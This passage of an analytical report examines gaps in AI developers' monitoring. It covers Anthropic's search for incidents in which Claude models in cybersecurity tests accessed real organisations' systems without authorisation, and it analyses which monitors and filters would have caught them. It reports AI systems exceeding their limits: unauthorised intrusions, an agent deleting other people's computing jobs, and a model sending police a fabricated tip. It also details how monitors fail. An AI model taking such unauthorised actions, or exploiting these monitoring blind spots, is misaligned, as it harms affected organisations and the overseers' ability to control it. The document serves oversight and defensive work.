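| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own test records and stops all cybersecurity tests |
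| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its findings |

The search covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

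In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. In September Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent to find relevant records because there were so many records to search and the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

It was reasonable to prioritise speed in the first search because, as with the Medicare breach, every day of delay left the affected organisations exposed. If Anthropic had notified nobody until it published the results of a wider search on 9 September, the first three organisations would have waited another 44 days. A more complete search would have helped the fourth, but delaying the other three warnings would not have.

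The better approach would have been to start a slower, systematic search on the same day and publish its scope. Anthropic ran a much wider search only after it had found the fourth incident. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

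This is more reassuring than the July result, but finding four known incidents is a small test. By the same calculation as for OpenAI's monitor, a search that catches four out of four could still miss up to 53% of such cases. The people who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like.

Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes less serious cases from an October report in which Anthropic disclosed further improper actions on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while demonstrating how to use web pages. The police system treated it as spam. This did not happen in a cybersecurity test, so a search limited to those tests would have missed it.

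The hurry also affected Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. A quick search can provide enough evidence to warn the victims early, even if it doesn't provide enough to determine the cause.

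### A weak detector and one that is switched off

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. None of these monitors had been protecting the tests at the time:

| Monitor | Result on the three incidents | Why it wasn't protecting the tests |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught this behaviour reliably | Anthropic built them afterwards |
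| Cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three | Tests ran without the filters used in public products |
| Filters for Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two | The same |
| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed one | Anthropic built them afterwards |

The last monitor is a weak detector. It missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because it accepted that model's mistaken view that nothing real was at stake. Improving it will take research. The Fable 5 filters were good detectors, but Anthropic left them off to measure what the models could do without them, so it needed some other protection.

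The share of all problems that a detector catches is

overall recall = share of problems in monitored channels × recall in those channels

Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests in a year. A filter covers 900 of them and catches 95% of those, or 855. The other 100 go through an unfiltered channel. Raising the filter's catch rate to 99% would catch 36 more requests, while extending the existing filter to the unfiltered channel would catch 95 more. The gain from extending it would be larger if dangerous people sought out the unfiltered channel.

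Tests of the filter measure only the second term. The protections in the February risk report included bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding ways past the filters. Anthropic would have learned nothing about the contractors from even an excellent bug bounty result, because the contractors' messages never reached a filter.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those in outside partners' systems. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had automated monitors review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. A random 1% sample of all runs would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven, and a 95% chance would have required sampling about 35% of runs.

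Staff time limits review even on the channels Anthropic monitors. According to thezvi, Anthropic's staff read about 50 records of internal AI use a week. Before records reach them, a second automatic stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Without this stage, 50 false alarms a week would become 9,250, which would take more than 3,000 hours to read. Anthropic could relax the stage a little if it hired more readers, but they would still see nothing from a channel that sends no alerts.

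Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed correct alerts about some flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert.

### Listing every channel

A developer could start by listing every way people or models can use its systems: public products, contractors, staff, training, internal tests, outside testers and partners with early access. For each one, the list would show whether blocking and recording are on, who is responsible and when someone last confirmed this. The contractors' platforms would have stood out if anyone had listed them and tried to fill in these details.

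But people can list only the channels they remember. The developer should therefore compare the list with a record that someone keeps for another purpose, such as a log of computing use. If its machines produced a trillion tokens in a month and the monitors received only 940 billion, the other 60 billion went through channels the monitors didn't cover. Such a comparison might have revealed the contractors' exchanges, which numbered about 12 million a month.

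Anthropic plans to collect and centralise records of all its critical AI development and have AI analyse them, a goal it calls "eyes on everything" and has not yet reached. In one case that thezvi describes, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored started agents, also unmonitored, on computers with very sensitive resources. One agent accidentally deleted other people's computing jobs, which is how the problem was discovered. An agent that had done something less disruptive might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such computers.

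### Planting requests that a filter should block

A filter can be listed as on when it is off, so someone has to test it. The developer can regularly send every channel a harmless test request that the filter should block. If a working filter catches 90% of such requests, the chance that it misses three in a row is one in a thousand. Three tests in May 2025 would almost certainly have exposed the contractor gap.

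Measuring how *well* a filter works takes far more tests. With 100 planted requests, a developer could measure a recall of 90% only to within about 6 percentage points. It makes sense to run a few tests on every channel daily and occasionally run a larger set of subtle examples that the filter's designers haven't seen.

The same idea works for test environments. Before a security test starts, a program can try to reach an outside website from inside the supposedly isolated environment. One successful connection shows that the isolation has failed, without anyone having to read a transcript. Anthropic now asks outside partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, monitor each run as it happens, and state clearly what the model may access. According to Exame, Anthropic has also restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its controls work.

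Planted tests can't cover a channel that is missing from the list, and they find only the faults someone thought to test for. Anthropic said in September that none of its tests had included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has added such a test, but thinks other gaps in its evaluations are likely. It also said the contractor platforms made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

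### What outside reviewers can see

Anthropic had to gather its records in one place for METR, which helped expose the fourth incident before METR had read any transcripts. Preparing for an outside investigation can force a company to find out what its own records contain. To investigate the four incidents, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks.

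METR had much narrower access for its October review of Anthropic's August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

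Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to show reviewers more than the public sees. The weaker monitoring also makes the low rating fragile, since a more capable model could remove the main reason for that rating even if the monitoring stayed the same.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after it commented. Access was probably the more important limit. A reviewer who had read only the February report could have questioned every argument about the filters without learning that 50,000 people were using the models without them. To find a channel missing from a report, a reviewer needs computing records, lists of accounts and staff who are free to answer questions.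 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August edition.

### Questions from Congress and lessons from competitors

In a letter of 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones (Casar 2026). A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth. Casar considered Anthropic's earlier reply to Congress insufficient, and argued that nothing in it suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

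He also asked whether anyone had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the test environments' network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. A monitor based on these logs would not have made the mistake that Anthropic's reasoning monitor made with Mythos 5. Anthropic had already conceded in July that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

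OpenAI's disclosure supports Casar's criticism. Within three days of it, Anthropic had found incidents dating back to April that its own monitoring had not detected. Companies should therefore treat a competitor's incident as a reason to search their own records immediately. Such a search takes fairly little work because the other company has already shown what to look for, and it is more likely than usual to find something when companies train and test models in similar ways.

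The weakness of this approach is that staff will tend to look for the same problem in the same place, as Anthropic did when it first searched cybersecurity tests because OpenAI's incident had occurred in one. The approach also depends on companies disclosing embarrassing failures. Anthropic said it published the contractor gap partly so that other developers would check for the same gap, but The Next Web noted in August that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Any competitor could start by sending one test request through a contractor's account to see whether the filter blocks it.
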